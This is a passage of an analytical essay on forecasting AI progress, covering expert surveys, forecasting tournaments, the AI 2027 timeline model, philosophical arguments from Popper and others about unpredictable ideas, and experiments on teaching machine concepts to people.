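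Sarma and colleagues explain the gap between the answers to the two questions by noting that full automation requires deployment as well as capability. That would be a good explanation if Grace had asked when employers would replace their workers. But she asked when suitable machines "could be built", and she regarded the two questions as different ways of asking the same thing.

The order of the questions may explain more. People who have just considered several particular jobs may still be thinking of the hardest ones, while "every task" brings nothing specific to mind. Alexander adds that many respondents worked on narrow problems, such as helping robot arms assemble cars, and might never have thought about human-level AI in these terms. He compares them with Americans in a 2010 poll, more of whom supported military service by gay people when the question called them "gays" than when it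 called them "homosexuals". People without a settled opinion form one when asked, and the wording affects their answer.

Smaller inconsistencies support this. When Grace asked for the year in which AI would have a 50% chance of classifying images in a certain way, the answer was 2020. When she asked for the chance that AI could do it by 2026, the answer was also 50%. So journalists can accurately cite the same survey for either 2047 or 2116, and neither date deserves much confidence.

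The median forecast for high-level machine intelligence moved 13 years earlier between Grace's 2022 and 2023 surveys, a period in which ChatGPT came out. Both surveys used the same wording, so wording cannot explain the shift.

### Gold at the Mathematical Olympiad

The experts in Grace's surveys were not experienced forecasters and had no reason to spend long on their answers. The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of 2022 was a more careful exercise. It brought together 169 superforecasters and specialists, who tried to persuade one another and could revise their forecasts. By 2025, 38 of its 172 questions had known outcomes, and the organisers published the results in Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*

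Four of the questions were about AI's performance on tests. The table shows the probability that each group had given to what actually happened:

| Test | Superforecasters | Specialists |
|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

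Kokotajlo's 2021 story, in which chatbots become capable agents by 2025, was a better guide to this period than the superforecasters' numbers. Those numbers were wrong in the same direction on four tests, which is hard to explain as bad luck, even though progress on one test usually comes with progress on the others.

The forecasters were too optimistic about green energy, so they were not simply cautious about technology. Superforecasters expected hydrogen from renewable electricity to cost $4.50 a kilogram in 2024, and specialists expected $3.50, but it cost $7.50. They also expected machines to remove at least thirty times as much carbon dioxide from the air as was actually removed. People sometimes overestimate AI progress too, as respondents to a separate survey did when they predicted the 2025 scores on SWE-bench.

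Paul Christiano and Eliezer Yudkowsky also made forecasts about the Olympiad. They disagreed about whether AI would advance gradually or in sudden jumps, and in late 2021 they looked for a question that would be settled sooner. Christiano gave less than an 8% chance that AI would win gold by 2025, and Yudkowsky gave at least 16%. Because Yudkowsky gave the outcome at least twice the probability, someone who had thought the two men equally likely to have the better understanding of AI should favour him by at least two to one after the medal. This is a modest gain for Yudkowsky, as both men thought AI was more likely to fail. The medal is also weak evidence about whether AI advances gradually or in jumps, because a steep but continuous improvement could have produced it as easily as a jump.

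Across all 38 questions, superforecasters and specialists were about equally accurate, and both did far better than educated members of the public. However, individual forecasters did not beat two simple rules, one predicting no change and the other extending the current trend. The Forecasting Research Institute explains that such rules suited many of the questions, which were about unlikely events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly. The no-change rule would presumably have done worse if more of the questions had been about AI.

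The median of everyone's forecasts was about one standard deviation more accurate than a typical individual's, though it still did not beat the rule that extended the trend. Stories can't be combined in this way, because a set of 169 scenarios has no median.

### A Millennium Prize Problem

In a newer test, run in August and September 2025, 277 experts on the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) gave the probability that AI would "solve or substantially assist in solving" one of the Millennium Prize Problems. According to LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025), the median expert gave 10% by 2027, 20% by 2030 and 60% by 2040. The experts disagreed widely. For 2040, a quarter gave 81% or more and a quarter gave 30% or less. The highest tenth of forecasts were at least 95%, and the lowest tenth were no more than 10%.

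Experts who gave low forecasts pointed out that mathematicians had solved only one of the seven Millennium problems in 25 years. They argued that known techniques can solve an Olympiad question in an afternoon, whereas a Millennium problem can take up a whole career. Many thought that language models could not produce deep new ideas and that developers would need entirely different designs. One cited the president of the Clay Mathematics Institute, who had said in June 2025 that AI was very far from making a serious contribution to these problems.

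Experts with high forecasts stressed that mathematics is easy to check and that AI had been improving quickly. They often cited the head of Google DeepMind, who had said in January 2025 that his company was close to solving one of the problems and might need "a year or year and a half". The problem was later identified as Navier–Stokes.

In September 2026 OpenAI settled the Navier–Stokes problem, which is about whether the equations for the motion of fluids always have smooth solutions. TechSpot reports that an unreleased model took 88 hours, coordinated as many as 10,000 AI agents and produced a computer-checkable proof. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) reports that Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University announced a stronger solution on 20 November. On the same day Alpöge released the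 proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude. So AI had helped solve two of the problems within about fourteen months of the survey.

If the 2040 question resolves as "yes", an expert who gave 81% will get a Brier score of 0.036 and one who gave 30% will get 0.49. The reasons given for the forecasts are as informative as the scores. The argument from the slow human record failed, as did the claim that the methods of 2025 could never go beyond known techniques. The DeepMind statement was right about the problem and off by only a couple of months on the date, but another company solved it, so anyone who relied on the statement made a good forecast partly by luck.

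The error in the 2030 forecasts is harder to judge because the question counts only solutions that the Clay Mathematics Institute recognises. Some forecasters gave low answers because they expected mathematical progress to be slow, others because they expected journals to be slow, and the published median doesn't separate these reasons.

The rules also depend on people being able to read the proof. A panel of five specialists must decide whether AI's contribution was "original, important, and likely could not have been produced without the AI", in the Forecasting Research Institute's words. But Torres (2026) reports in *No. 035* that Alpöge released only computer code, because written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages. The checks establish that the code proves the statement, but they don't explain how. Specialists will easily agree that people could not have produced this proof alone,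 but they may need years to judge what is original in it. It is also unclear what kind of journal would publish it.

Another forecasting question, Metaculus' *When will AI solve a Millennium Problem* (2024), would treat the same proof differently. It counts only a solution by AI "operating independently" that appears in a peer-reviewed journal. Alpöge directed Claude for months, so the Riemann proof would not count even after publication, though OpenAI's Navier–Stokes result might. At one point, the median prediction from the question's 17 forecasters was December 2035.

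### How the panel's forecasts have moved

In April and May 2026 the panel answered one of its first questions again. The question uses a scale by the statistician Nate Silver that ranks technologies by their effect on society. Credit cards are at level 7, electricity at level 8, agriculture at level 9 and the rise of humans at level 10. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that, among people who answered both times, the experts' average for AI in 2040 rose from 7.86 to 8.06. The superforecasters' average rose from 7.50 to 7.89, and the public's barely changed. Experts now give an average probability of 35% to level 8, 24% to level 9 and 11% to level 10.

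These changes are small given nine months of rapid progress, and 11% of participants lowered their estimate by more than a full level. The survey also came before the autumn's mathematical results. The superforecasters, however, have changed more than the experts. They were more sceptical about AI than the experts in the 2022 tournament, but on several questions they now expect faster progress than the experts do.

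One of those questions was when AI would complete software tasks that take a skilled person eight hours, with an 80% success rate. The median superforecaster said 2028, the median expert 2030 and the median member of the public 2037. When the survey began, the best system managed 1.5-hour tasks. Reaching eight hours from there takes about 2.4 doublings, which would happen by autumn 2027 at METR's long-run pace of one doubling every seven months. Starting from the 3 hours and 6 minutes that METR measured before the survey closed, the same pace would reach eight hours in early 2027.

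So the experts expected the trend to slow sharply. They may have had good reasons, such as a shortage of computing power. But individual forecasters in the tournament could not beat trend extrapolation, so anyone who predicts such a large departure from a trend should be able to say what will cause it.

### The curve behind AI 2027

Extending a trend also requires a decision about its shape. *AI 2027* came with a computer model of when AI would become a "superhuman coder", able to do an AI researcher's programming much faster and more cheaply than a person. In one version, the forecasters started from METR's time horizon at 80% success, which was 15 minutes in early 2025, and estimated how long it would take to reach a much higher level. Eli Lifland set the required time horizon at ten years, and another forecaster set it at six weeks.

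Each of them put about 40% of their probability on a curve that was steeper than exponential. The first doubling took 4.5 months and each later doubling took 10% less time than the one before. If *T*₀ is the length of the first doubling and *α* is the reduction, then *n* doublings take

*t* = *T*₀ × (1 − (1 − *α*)ⁿ) / *α*

The time horizon *H* starts at *H*₀ and doubles *n* times. Solving the equation for *n* gives the horizon at time *t*:

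*H*(*t*) = *H*₀ × (1 − *αt*/*T*₀)^(ln 2 / ln(1 − *α*))

The exponent is negative, so the horizon becomes infinite when the bracket reaches zero, at *t* = *T*₀/*α*. With the forecasters' figures this happens after 4.5 ÷ 0.1, or 45 months. The next table compares this curve with one on which every doubling takes 4.5 months:

| Months from the start | Constant doubling time | Each doubling 10% shorter |
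|---|---|---|
| 0 | 15 minutes | 15 minutes |
| 13 | 1 hour 51 minutes | 2 hours 21 minutes |
| 24 | 10 hours | 38 hours |
| 36 | 64 hours | about 9,900 hours |
| 45 | 256 hours | infinite |

A computational physicist who worked through the code in 2025 objected that neither the starting horizon nor the level required affects the date when this curve becomes infinite. To test this, someone ran the model with a starting horizon of 15 nanoseconds instead of 15 minutes, and the single most likely date for the superhuman coder was still in 2026. The forecast therefore depends mostly on the assumed shape of the curve and barely on how good AI is today.

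The physicist's other main objection was that the measurements could not support that choice. METR had only eleven data points. One curve that fitted them closely became infinite before 2030, while another that fitted equally well reached a horizon of only a few months by then. The model also assumed that AI helps speed up research. Applied to past years, it implied that progress in 2025 was 66% faster than in 2022, although one of the forecasters had estimated that AI tools had added only 3–30%.

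Lifland read the criticism before publication. In response, he removed one of the arguments for the steep curve and agreed that a widely shared graph did not represent the model. In a revised version, he replaced the fixed 10% reduction with a range. He still disagreed about the method, and he had a reasonable case for a curve that steepens. Someone who can do a one-week programming task may need few additional skills to do a one-year task, so later doublings could be easier than earlier ones. The physicist doubted this, because AI has many more worked examples of short tasks to learn from than of long ones.

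The team also said it preferred another version of the model, which started from the date when AI would match the best human experts on a set of research tasks. The write-up showed a curve fitted to past scores on those tasks, but the code used the forecasters' own estimates of the date instead. Lifland replied that the curve had informed the estimates. That is a legitimate way to forecast, but a reader who saw the curve could easily have mistaken a result based largely on judgment for a calculation.

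METR measured 3 hours and 6 minutes about thirteen months after the model's start, which is above both curves in the table. The forecasters were therefore right to expect a steep rise. The measurement is weak evidence for the curve shape they chose, because the two curves are only half an hour apart at thirteen months. They differ by a factor of about four a year later, and almost 300 a year after that.

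The model ran many simulations with different values and produced a range of dates, which a story cannot do. But such a range includes only the uncertainty the forecasters put into it. The original version used the same starting horizon and 10% in every simulation, so its range did not cover the possibility that either was wrong.

### Tasks with no trend to extend

Forecasters can extrapolate trends only in things that someone already measures. Erdil (2025), in *What AI can currently do is not the story*, argues that extrapolation works well for tasks AI can already do to some extent and badly for tasks it cannot yet do at all. His best example is a 2016 table of AI's capabilities by the AI researcher Andrew Ng, which omits answering questions, generating images, programming and mathematics. Someone who extrapolated from every entry in that table would have predicted better versions of the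 AI of 2016 and missed nearly everything people now use AI for.

Erdil makes the same complaint about an estimate by the economist Daron Acemoglu, who in 2024 expected AI to raise economic output by about 0.7% over ten years. He started from a finding that language models could affect about 20% of tasks, weighted by wages. Another study suggested that automation would be worth its cost for 23% of those tasks, or 4.6% of all tasks. He assumed savings of 30% on labour, and since labour makes up about half the cost of these tasks, the total saving is 15%. Multiplying 4.6% by 15% gives about 0.7%.

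Erdil accepts this as a reasonable estimate for a technology that remains "LLMs, but better". The weak point is the 20%, which is the share of tasks exposed to the AI of the time. If AI learns new kinds of work, that share will grow. The calculation is a simplified story in numerical form because it holds the share fixed over a period when it was likely to change.

For tasks that AI cannot yet do, Erdil would start from the human brain, which shows that a certain amount of computation is enough. Developers can already match his estimates of the brain's computing power and of the data a person learns from, but they lack an equally good learning algorithm. Evolution produced one using at most 10⁴⁵ operations, and Erdil estimates that people have used between 10²⁶ and 10³⁰ on AI so far. He assumes that the amount needed is equally likely to fall in any of the powers of ten between that total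 and 10⁴⁵, and that the total will grow a thousandfold by 2030. Starting from 10³⁰, that growth would cover 3 of the remaining 15 powers of ten, which gives a 20% chance. Erdil halves this to allow for errors in the argument, and gets 10% for human-level AI by 2030. He considers this too low because developers could make up for a worse algorithm with more computing power.

The method's main advantage is that it allows for abilities nobody has yet observed in a machine. Its weakness is that the result depends heavily on the assumed range. If the upper limit were 10⁴⁰, the 20% would become 30%, and starting from 10²⁶ with the original limit would make it 16%. No measurements of AI can show which range is right. The estimate is also of little use for predicting what human-level AI will do, though Erdil expects AI to reach human level earlier in scientific reasoning than in movement and perception,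 for which evolution has given people much better algorithms.

Erdil's argument is consistent with the success of trend extrapolation in the tournament. The organisers needed questions whose answers could be measured a few years later, and that favours quantities with past data. Few people in 2016 would have thought to ask how many people would be using AI chatbots for company ten years later. The panel now asks about this, and *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* reports that its median expert expects 15% of American adults to use chatbots for company daily by 2030.

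### What numbers add

Questions like the one about companionship cover the part of the future that the detailed scenarios got most wrong. The panel also expects AI to assist in 18% of American working hours by 2030, about four times the level in 2025. Although a scenario writer can describe an office full of AI systems without giving such a figure, a numerical forecast can later be checked to see whether it was off by 5 points or 50.

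Grading numerical forecasts showed in less than a year that researchers in 2022 had underestimated how fast AI would progress. Superforecasters have become more willing to expect rapid progress since they did poorly on the AI questions, although those results may not be the cause. A scenario is harder to grade because its writers have to decide how to combine dozens of loosely worded claims before they can say whether it was too fast or too slow.

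But accuracy on short-term questions has not yet shown whose long-term forecasts to trust. The Forecasting Research Institute found correlations close to zero between tournament participants' accuracy on short-term questions and their estimates of various risks to humanity by 2100. Only 38 questions had resolved, few of them about AI, so a relationship may still appear.

The next large group of tournament questions resolves in 2030. One of them is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and specialists 9%. The organisers will be able to score these forecasts precisely, but only as predictions of Bostrom's opinion.

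## Predicting ideas that nobody has had yet

The 2016 table of AI's abilities that Erdil criticised did not mention chatbots or image generators, but its readers would have understood an entry for "answers questions" or "draws pictures". Other omissions are harder to fix because what is missing depends on an idea nobody has had yet. Several philosophers have argued that much of the future cannot be predicted because it depends on such ideas. If they are right, the problem is worse for AI than for most subjects, because progress in AI consists largely of new ideas and AI systems have begun to produce some themselves.

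### Popper's argument

The best-known argument is Karl Popper's, in the preface to *The Poverty of Historicism* (1957). Popper used "historicism" for theories that claim to have found laws of historical development and to predict from them what must happen next. One of his targets was Marx, who held that capitalism would necessarily give way to socialism. McDonough (2021), in *Popper's Argument against Spengler's "Historicism"*, sets out the argument in five steps:

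1. The growth of human knowledge strongly influences the course of history.
2. Nobody can predict, by rational or scientific methods, how scientific knowledge will grow.
3. Therefore nobody can predict the future course of history.
4. Therefore there can be no theory of history comparable to theoretical physics.
5. Therefore historicism, which tries to find such a theory, fails.

Steps 1 and 2 are the premises, and Popper considered step 2 decisive. Anyone who knew today what people will discover tomorrow would already have discovered it. McDonough gives the example of Thomas Malthus, who predicted mass starvation because population was growing faster than the food supply. Malthus relied on the best knowledge of his time, but he could not know what people would later learn about growing food, managing land and controlling population.

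### The wheel and the tree

Alasdair MacIntyre applied the point to inventions in *After Virtue* (1981). He argued that nobody could have predicted the invention of the wheel, because a full prediction would have had to explain what a wheel was, and whoever first explained that would have invented it. His argument is about the idea of the wheel, which someone could have had years before a carpenter built one.

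In *After Virtue*, MacIntyre counts conceptual innovation as one of four sources of unpredictability in human affairs. The other three are that people cannot predict their own choices before making them, that they try to outguess one another as players do in a game, and that trivial accidents can have large effects. He had argued earlier, in *Predictability and Explanation in the Social Sciences* (1972), that attempts to explain society scientifically were bound to fail. Morrison (1972), in *Do Social Events Defy Scientific Prediction?*, rejected this because it would mean that there could never be any social science. MacIntyre is more moderate in *After Virtue*, where he accepts that people can predict a good deal about one another and need to do so to live well.

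The philosopher Charles Taylor accepted much of MacIntyre's case but thought it did not need the appeal to unpredictability. In *A Response to MacIntyre* (1972), he argued that many events are unpredictable because the way people interpret themselves is part of what those events are. Companionship with chatbots may be an example. A forecaster can estimate how many people will talk to a chatbot every day in 2040. But whether those conversations amount to friendship, therapy or a hobby depends partly on how the people having them see them, and they may see them in a way that has no equivalent now.

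Nicholas Rescher argued in *The problem of future knowledge* (2012) that a forecast becomes less secure as it becomes more detailed. If we estimate that a tree is about 25 feet tall, we can be quite sure that its height is within 5 feet of that, virtually certain that it is within 10, and absolutely sure that it is between an inch and a hundred yards. Similarly, we can safely say that future science will predict and control nature better than ours does, but trying to say how is hopeless.

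The conjunction rule also applies to ranges. A tree is at least as likely to be between 15 and 35 feet tall as between 20 and 30, because every tree in the narrower range is also in the wider one. This trade-off between precision and confidence is only strict for a fixed amount of evidence. With a tape measure, we could give the height to the nearest inch and be more confident than before. A forecaster who wants to know how AI systems will learn in 2040 can study current research, which may improve a guess, but can't measure the answer directly.

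Rescher also claimed that the more important an innovation is, the harder it is to predict, because being unpredictable is part of what makes it important. This goes too far, since physicists predicted the Higgs boson in 1964, and its discovery in 2012 was one of the most important in their field for decades. Rescher could reply that the real innovation was the theory of 1964, which nobody had predicted. But if he reclassifies every predicted discovery as a mere confirmation, no example could count against his claim.

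### Testing the premises

Few people would dispute that knowledge strongly influences history. But McDonough notes an ambiguity in Popper's argument, because the first premise concerns human knowledge in general and the second concerns only scientific knowledge. Knowing how to reorganise a company's offices around AI, for example, may affect the economy more than another scientific paper would. It is less obvious that nobody could predict this kind of practical knowledge, since other companies may already have it.

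The second premise is true of only some discoveries, because people can often state an idea long before they know whether it is correct. Bernhard Riemann published his hypothesis in 1859. For the next 167 years, anyone could have predicted that mathematicians would one day prove it, and could have stated exactly what they would prove. But the proof that Alpöge and Claude found in 2026 was unpredictable in Popper's sense, since writing it down in advance would have meant proving the hypothesis. For a question with two possible answers, such as whether the Navier–Stokes equations always have smooth solutions, a forecaster could give each answer a probability. MacIntyre's wheel is a harder case because nobody had a question to which "the wheel" was a known possible answer.

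Popper conceded that his short defence of the second premise was not a logical proof. He later published one in *The Open Universe* (1982), which tries to show that no scientific predictor, whether a person or a calculating machine, can predict its own future results by scientific methods. The intuition is that if a machine outputs at noon the result it will reach at one o'clock, it has already reached that result at noon. This argument alone doesn't rule out one predictor forecasting another's results. A teacher can predict that a class will work out Pythagoras' theorem by Friday, because the teacher already knows it. Popper therefore extended the argument to whole societies of predictors. Nobody already knows the next century's science, so nobody can predict it the way the teacher predicts the class's result.

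Even so, the proof applies only to forecasts that state the content of future results. Rescher agrees that there is no inherent problem in predicting that somebody will make a certain discovery. A forecaster can also describe an invention by its function. Someone in the Stone Age could have predicted that people would find a way for one person to move a load that then took ten, without having any idea of a wheel. Rescher mentions the chemist Frederick Soddy, who speculated about atomic bombs, and the Nobel laureate Robert Millikan, who wrote soon afterwards that there was probably no appreciable subatomic energy to tap. Rescher uses this example to show how badly experts forecast science, but it also shows that Soddy could foresee the weapon before anyone had worked out the chain reaction that would set it off.

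Describing an invention only by its function leaves out its other effects. Our Stone Age forecaster would have expected easier transport but had no reason to expect gears or clocks. Likewise, someone in 2020 could have predicted that AI would solve hard mathematics problems by 2025 without foreseeing that it would do this by writing out its reasoning in ordinary language. That detail matters for safety because developers can read the reasoning and look for signs of misbehaviour.

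The step from the two premises to the conclusion is also weaker than it looks. Unpredictable discoveries can have a fairly predictable combined effect, much as an insurance company can estimate how many of its customers will die next year without knowing which ones. The number of transistors on a computer chip grew at a roughly steady rate for decades through a long series of inventions that nobody could have described at the start. Malthus could allow for better farming without knowing the chemistry of fertiliser. He expected the food supply to grow, but greatly underestimated how much.

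AI progress has also followed trends, but a new idea can still change the rate of progress, as reasoning models apparently did in 2024. Someone who had extended the earlier trend would have correctly predicted that AI would improve, but not how fast.

Popper wrote that his argument refutes predictions of history only so far as new knowledge may affect the events they describe. The number of forty-year-olds alive in 2050 depends mostly on births that have already happened, so the argument hardly affects forecasts of it. He also exempted conditional predictions, such as an economist's claim that a certain tax cut will have a certain effect if other conditions hold. Forecasts are also somewhat safer when discoveries take a long time to have effects. When factories took decades to reorganise around electricity, a discovery made one year could not upset a forecast for the next five. The delay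 is much shorter in AI, where a company can within months put a new training method into a product that millions of people use.

### Which forecasts of AI the argument affects

A forecast of AI is vulnerable to Popper's argument to the extent that it depends on the content of ideas nobody has had:

| Forecast | What it assumes about future ideas | How far the argument applies |
|---|---|---|
| AI will assist in 18% of American working hours by 2030 | Very little, because suitable tools already exist | Hardly at all |
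| AI will help to solve a Millennium Prize Problem by 2040 | That someone will find a proof | Only to the details of the proof |
| METR's time horizon will go on doubling every seven months | That useful ideas will arrive about as fast as before | Partly |
| Two particular research breakthroughs will speed up AI in 2027, as in *AI 2027* | Which ideas will work | Strongly |
| People in 2100 will care most about a certain moral question concerning AI | Which concepts they will use | Almost completely |

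The usual definitions of transformative AI describe what it can do or what effects it has, so forecasters can estimate the probability that it will arrive by some date without knowing how it will work. The estimate may still be inaccurate, because forecasters have to judge how many new ideas AI needs and how quickly people or machines will have them, and experts differ by decades on that.

Detailed stories are more likely to be wrong about future ideas because they have to name them. *AI 2027* gives two breakthroughs for early 2027, a way for models to think in their own internal numbers instead of words and a better way to train models on the results of long and expensive work. Researchers had already published early versions of both. Describing a breakthrough that nobody had thought of would have required making it first. The two methods are best read as stand-ins for whatever speeds up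 research, and the claim that something will speed it up deserves more trust than the claim that these methods will.

Popper's argument explains little of what has gone wrong so far. Kokotajlo's largest error in *What 2026 Looks Like* was political. He missed changes in company policy and ownership that everyone in 2021 had the concepts to describe. Forecasters also needed no new concepts to foresee that chip factories would be late or that the stock market would rise less than the story predicted. These failures fit MacIntyre's other sources of unpredictability, such as choices not yet made and rivals' reactions. New concepts may matter more over longer periods, since ideas build on one another and a forecast for 2060 depends on many more new ideas than a forecast for 2026.

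### A missing word and a missing concept

People who call the future of AI unimaginable may mean that something in it has no word yet, that nobody has the concept yet, or that people may be unable to understand it even after someone explains it. These obstacles affect forecasting in very different ways.

The lack of a standard term does little to stop people from predicting a technique, because they can describe it in ordinary words. In 2021 Kokotajlo expected language models to write down intermediate steps before answering, which he called "notes to self" and researchers now call chain of thought. He also expected developers to link several models into "bureaucracies", which people now call agent frameworks. He told Collier that a model that predicts text well can be trained to produce text, and can then use a lot of text to make gradual progress towards a better answer, including by searching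 the web. After that, one agent can call on another, and a third can review the work.

Unfamiliar names make a forecast harder to grade. A generous reader might match "bureaucracies of various designs" to almost any arrangement of models. Kokotajlo deserves credit mainly because he described what the parts would do, which readers can check.

A missing concept can mislead people because they sort new things into the categories they already have. In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom divided advanced AI into four types. An oracle answers questions. A genie carries out a command and then waits for the next one. A sovereign acts independently in the world to pursue broad, long-term goals. A tool is ordinary software without goals of its own. The pseudonymous writer janus argued in *Simulators* (2022) that language models like GPT-3 fit none of these types.

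A model that has learned only to predict text can continue almost any document. It can produce the words of a physicist, a liar or a fictional robot without having the aims of any of them. janus called such a model a simulator and its characters simulacra, comparing the model to the laws of physics and the characters to things that happen under those laws. This new concept changes the safety questions we would ask first, from whether an oracle answers truthfully to which character a simulator is producing and what in the prompt led to that character.

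Bostrom's list omitted a possibility that became important within a decade, but people in 2014 could have understood it. The description "a program that can continue any text in the style of its author" uses no new words. The old categories have also regained some of their usefulness. Developers now train their models heavily after the text-prediction stage, so a chatbot answers questions much like an oracle and a programming agent carries out instructions much like a genie. janus's concept describes the raw models of 2022 better than the finished products of 2026, although those products are built from raw models.

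Some missing concepts take much longer to teach. Rescher notes that the ancients did not know that a sword contains carbon or conducts electricity, and would not have understood this if told. Aristotle could have made sense of modern genetics only by learning science, starting with the basics. He presumably could have done this, as students do every year. Rescher's examples therefore involve concepts with many prerequisites, and they are not evidence that some concepts are beyond human understanding. Rescher adds that we can estimate how much gold remains undiscovered because we know the size of the earth, but nobody knows the total amount of knowledge to be found. For the same reason, forecasters have difficulty deciding how much probability to leave for possibilities missing from their lists.

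### New words for machine concepts

AI makes it possible to study concepts that people may be unable to grasp, because a machine may already have some. The usual example is the 37th move of the second game between DeepMind's program AlphaGo and the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, which astonished expert players in a game AlphaGo went on to win. *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary* (Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim, 2025) suggests that AlphaGo may have chosen the move using a general concept that no person had thought of. More broadly, the paper assumes that people and machines have different concepts even where they seem to agree, so that a machine's notion of a "good" answer will differ systematically from ours.

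One proposal is to invent new words for machine concepts, and for human concepts that machines lack. A useful new word has to be general enough to apply often and specific enough to be informative. Using a new word also helps researchers remember that a machine's concept may not be the familiar human one. New words can also be combined with other words, as "house" is in "houseboat" and "courthouse".

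One objection is that we don't need new words, because people can describe anything new with a longer combination of old ones. Hewitt and colleagues accept that such a description may be possible for any concept, but reply that it would be too long to use in practice. That is a good reason to invent words, but it undercuts their title, "We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary", because if a long description would do, we lack only a convenient name. They also acknowledge that a name doesn't supply understanding, and that new words work best for concepts just beyond what the learner can already manage alone. A second objection is that machines will come to share our concepts as they improve. Hewitt and colleagues expect the reverse once AI exceeds human ability, because it will then be doing things we don't know how to do.

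To show that the idea is practical, they added invented words to Gemma, a language model from Google. Inside such a model, a list of numbers called an embedding represents each word. They trained only the embedding *E* of the new word and left the rest of the model unchanged, choosing

*E*\* = the *E* that minimises the average of *L*(*x*, *y*⁺, *y*⁻)

Here *x* is a prompt containing the new word, *y*⁺ is a wanted response, *y*⁻ is an unwanted one, and *L* is a loss that falls as the model comes to favour *y*⁺ over *y*⁻. The word comes to mean whatever distinguishes the wanted responses from the unwanted ones.

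Two of the experiments taught the model a human concept. In one, the ordinary model never complied with requests for answers of 400–600 or 600–1,000 words on the prompts tested, but it often did when the request contained the new word for keeping to a length. In the other, the model had to guess a hidden number from 1 to 9. It nearly always guessed 5 or 7, so even after 100 guesses it had only about a 20% chance of having found the number, whereas someone guessing at random would have a 69% chance after ten. A new word for variety raised the model's chances substantially.

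Only the third experiment tested communication from machine to human. Gemma scored several of its own answers to each prompt, and the researchers trained a new word on the contrast between the highest-scoring and lowest-scoring ones. They then substituted the new word for "good" and asked for answers that were "extremely good" and "extremely not good". Gemma gave the first set an average score of 3.8 out of 5 and the second 3.2. It wrote effusively when asked for a tiramisu recipe that was good in this sense, and refused on safety grounds when asked for the opposite.

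The experiment revealed Gemma's preference for effusive answers and against refusals, which is evidence that new words can bring out a model's preferences. But this preference is easy to describe in plain English, so the experiment provides almost no evidence about whether people could learn a concept that is truly foreign to them.

### Teaching AlphaZero's chess to grandmasters

Schut, Tomašev and colleagues ran a more direct test in *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), using AlphaZero, a self-taught program that plays chess better than any person. They looked for patterns in the program's internal numbers that accompanied plans several moves long. They kept a pattern only if teaching it to another AI system helped that system, and if the pattern contained information found in AlphaZero's games but missing from human ones. They then turned each of these concepts into chess puzzles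 and relied on strong players to generalise from the examples, so they never had to put the concepts into words.

Four grandmasters took part, among them the former world champion Vladimir Kramnik and Dommaraju Gukesh, who won the title the following year. Each first solved a set of puzzles, then studied AlphaZero's solutions to them, and finally solved new puzzles based on the same concepts. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move. The published percentages correspond to these numbers of puzzles:

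| Grandmaster | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 (0%) | 5 of 12 (42%) |
| 2 | 4 of 12 (33%) | 7 of 12 (58%) |
| 3 | 3 of 12 (25%) | 5 of 12 (42%) |
| 4 | 6 of 16 (38%) | 7 of 16 (44%) |
| **Total** | **13 of 52 (25%)** | **24 of 52 (46%)** |

All four players improved, but the fourth solved only one more puzzle than before, and the group still missed more than half. Schut and colleagues describe no control group that practised without seeing AlphaZero's solutions, and they note that the puzzles varied in difficulty, so an easier second set could account for part of the improvement. But the scores may understate what the players learned, because the players often mentioned AlphaZero's move in their comments and then chose a different one.

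In one puzzle, a grandmaster moved a bishop straight to a natural square. AlphaZero first moved it two squares further, which provoked the opponent into advancing a pawn, and then brought it back. The pawn's advance exposed the opponent's king, so AlphaZero could give up its queen several moves later and still have the better position. After seeing the analysis, the grandmaster called the idea clever. The same player solved none of the four puzzles on this concept before the lesson and two of four afterwards.

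Provoking a pawn in this way is a familiar trick, and so is a queen sacrifice, though it is rare. AlphaZero was unusual in how it combined and weighed such ideas, valuing pieces less than people do and space and activity more. The lesson failed in another case, where the concept was to give up material for space. A player who had found AlphaZero's move in a puzzle before the lesson rejected it in a similar puzzle afterwards. So most of what the grandmasters lacked may have been a better sense of when familiar concepts apply, and practice can apparently supply some of that.

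The experiment suggests that people can acquire some of a superhuman machine's knowledge, but it could not have found a concept that people are unable to learn. The researchers discarded whatever they could not teach to another AI system, and they searched only for patterns with a simple mathematical form. The people they taught were among the world's best chess players, and a concept that Kramnik can learn may be far beyond an amateur. Chess also has fixed rules that both sides know, so a grandmaster can see why AlphaZero's plan wins by playing it out. Predicting what a mind more capable than the forecaster will do outside a game is a separate problem.

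AlphaZero's advantage also comes partly from calculation, which people can't learn from a lesson. The computer-checked proof of the Riemann hypothesis poses a similar problem on a much larger scale. Mathematicians have understood the hypothesis since 1859, and they know the rules that each step of the proof follows, but nobody can keep all 250,000 pages in mind. The proof may contain an idea that someone will eventually explain in ten pages, or it may be only a mass of separate cases.

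## Giving weight to possibilities nobody has listed

A forecaster can leave some probability for futures that nobody has thought of. Giving three futures of AI probabilities of 50%, 30% and 20% leaves nothing for a fourth, but reducing them to 45%, 27% and 18% leaves 10%. It is hard to justify that 10%, or to know how to change it when new evidence arrives or somebody thinks of another future.

### Unawareness and uncertainty

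Unawareness means not having thought of a possibility at all, or having thought of it only in very coarse terms. In ordinary uncertainty, people know what might happen and can say how likely each outcome is, as when drawing a ball from a bag of 50 red and 50 black balls.

Economists use the term Knightian uncertainty, after Frank Knight, for situations where people have no good basis for a probability. Suppose someone draws a ball from a bag of 100 red and black balls in unknown proportions. They can't say how likely red is, but they know the ball will be red or black. If the bag also contains a wasp, and that possibility has never occurred to them, the problem is unawareness. A range such as "20% to 80% for red" expresses Knightian uncertainty well, but it doesn't account for the wasp. Some writers use Knight's term for both problems, which hides this difference.

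A forecaster can't give a current example of a possibility they are completely unaware of, because thinking of it would make them aware of it. Coarse awareness is easier to illustrate. Many people have considered the possibility that AI will transform medicine by 2040, but that phrase covers both a cure for most cancers and software that only does the paperwork.

### Splitting a possibility and adding one

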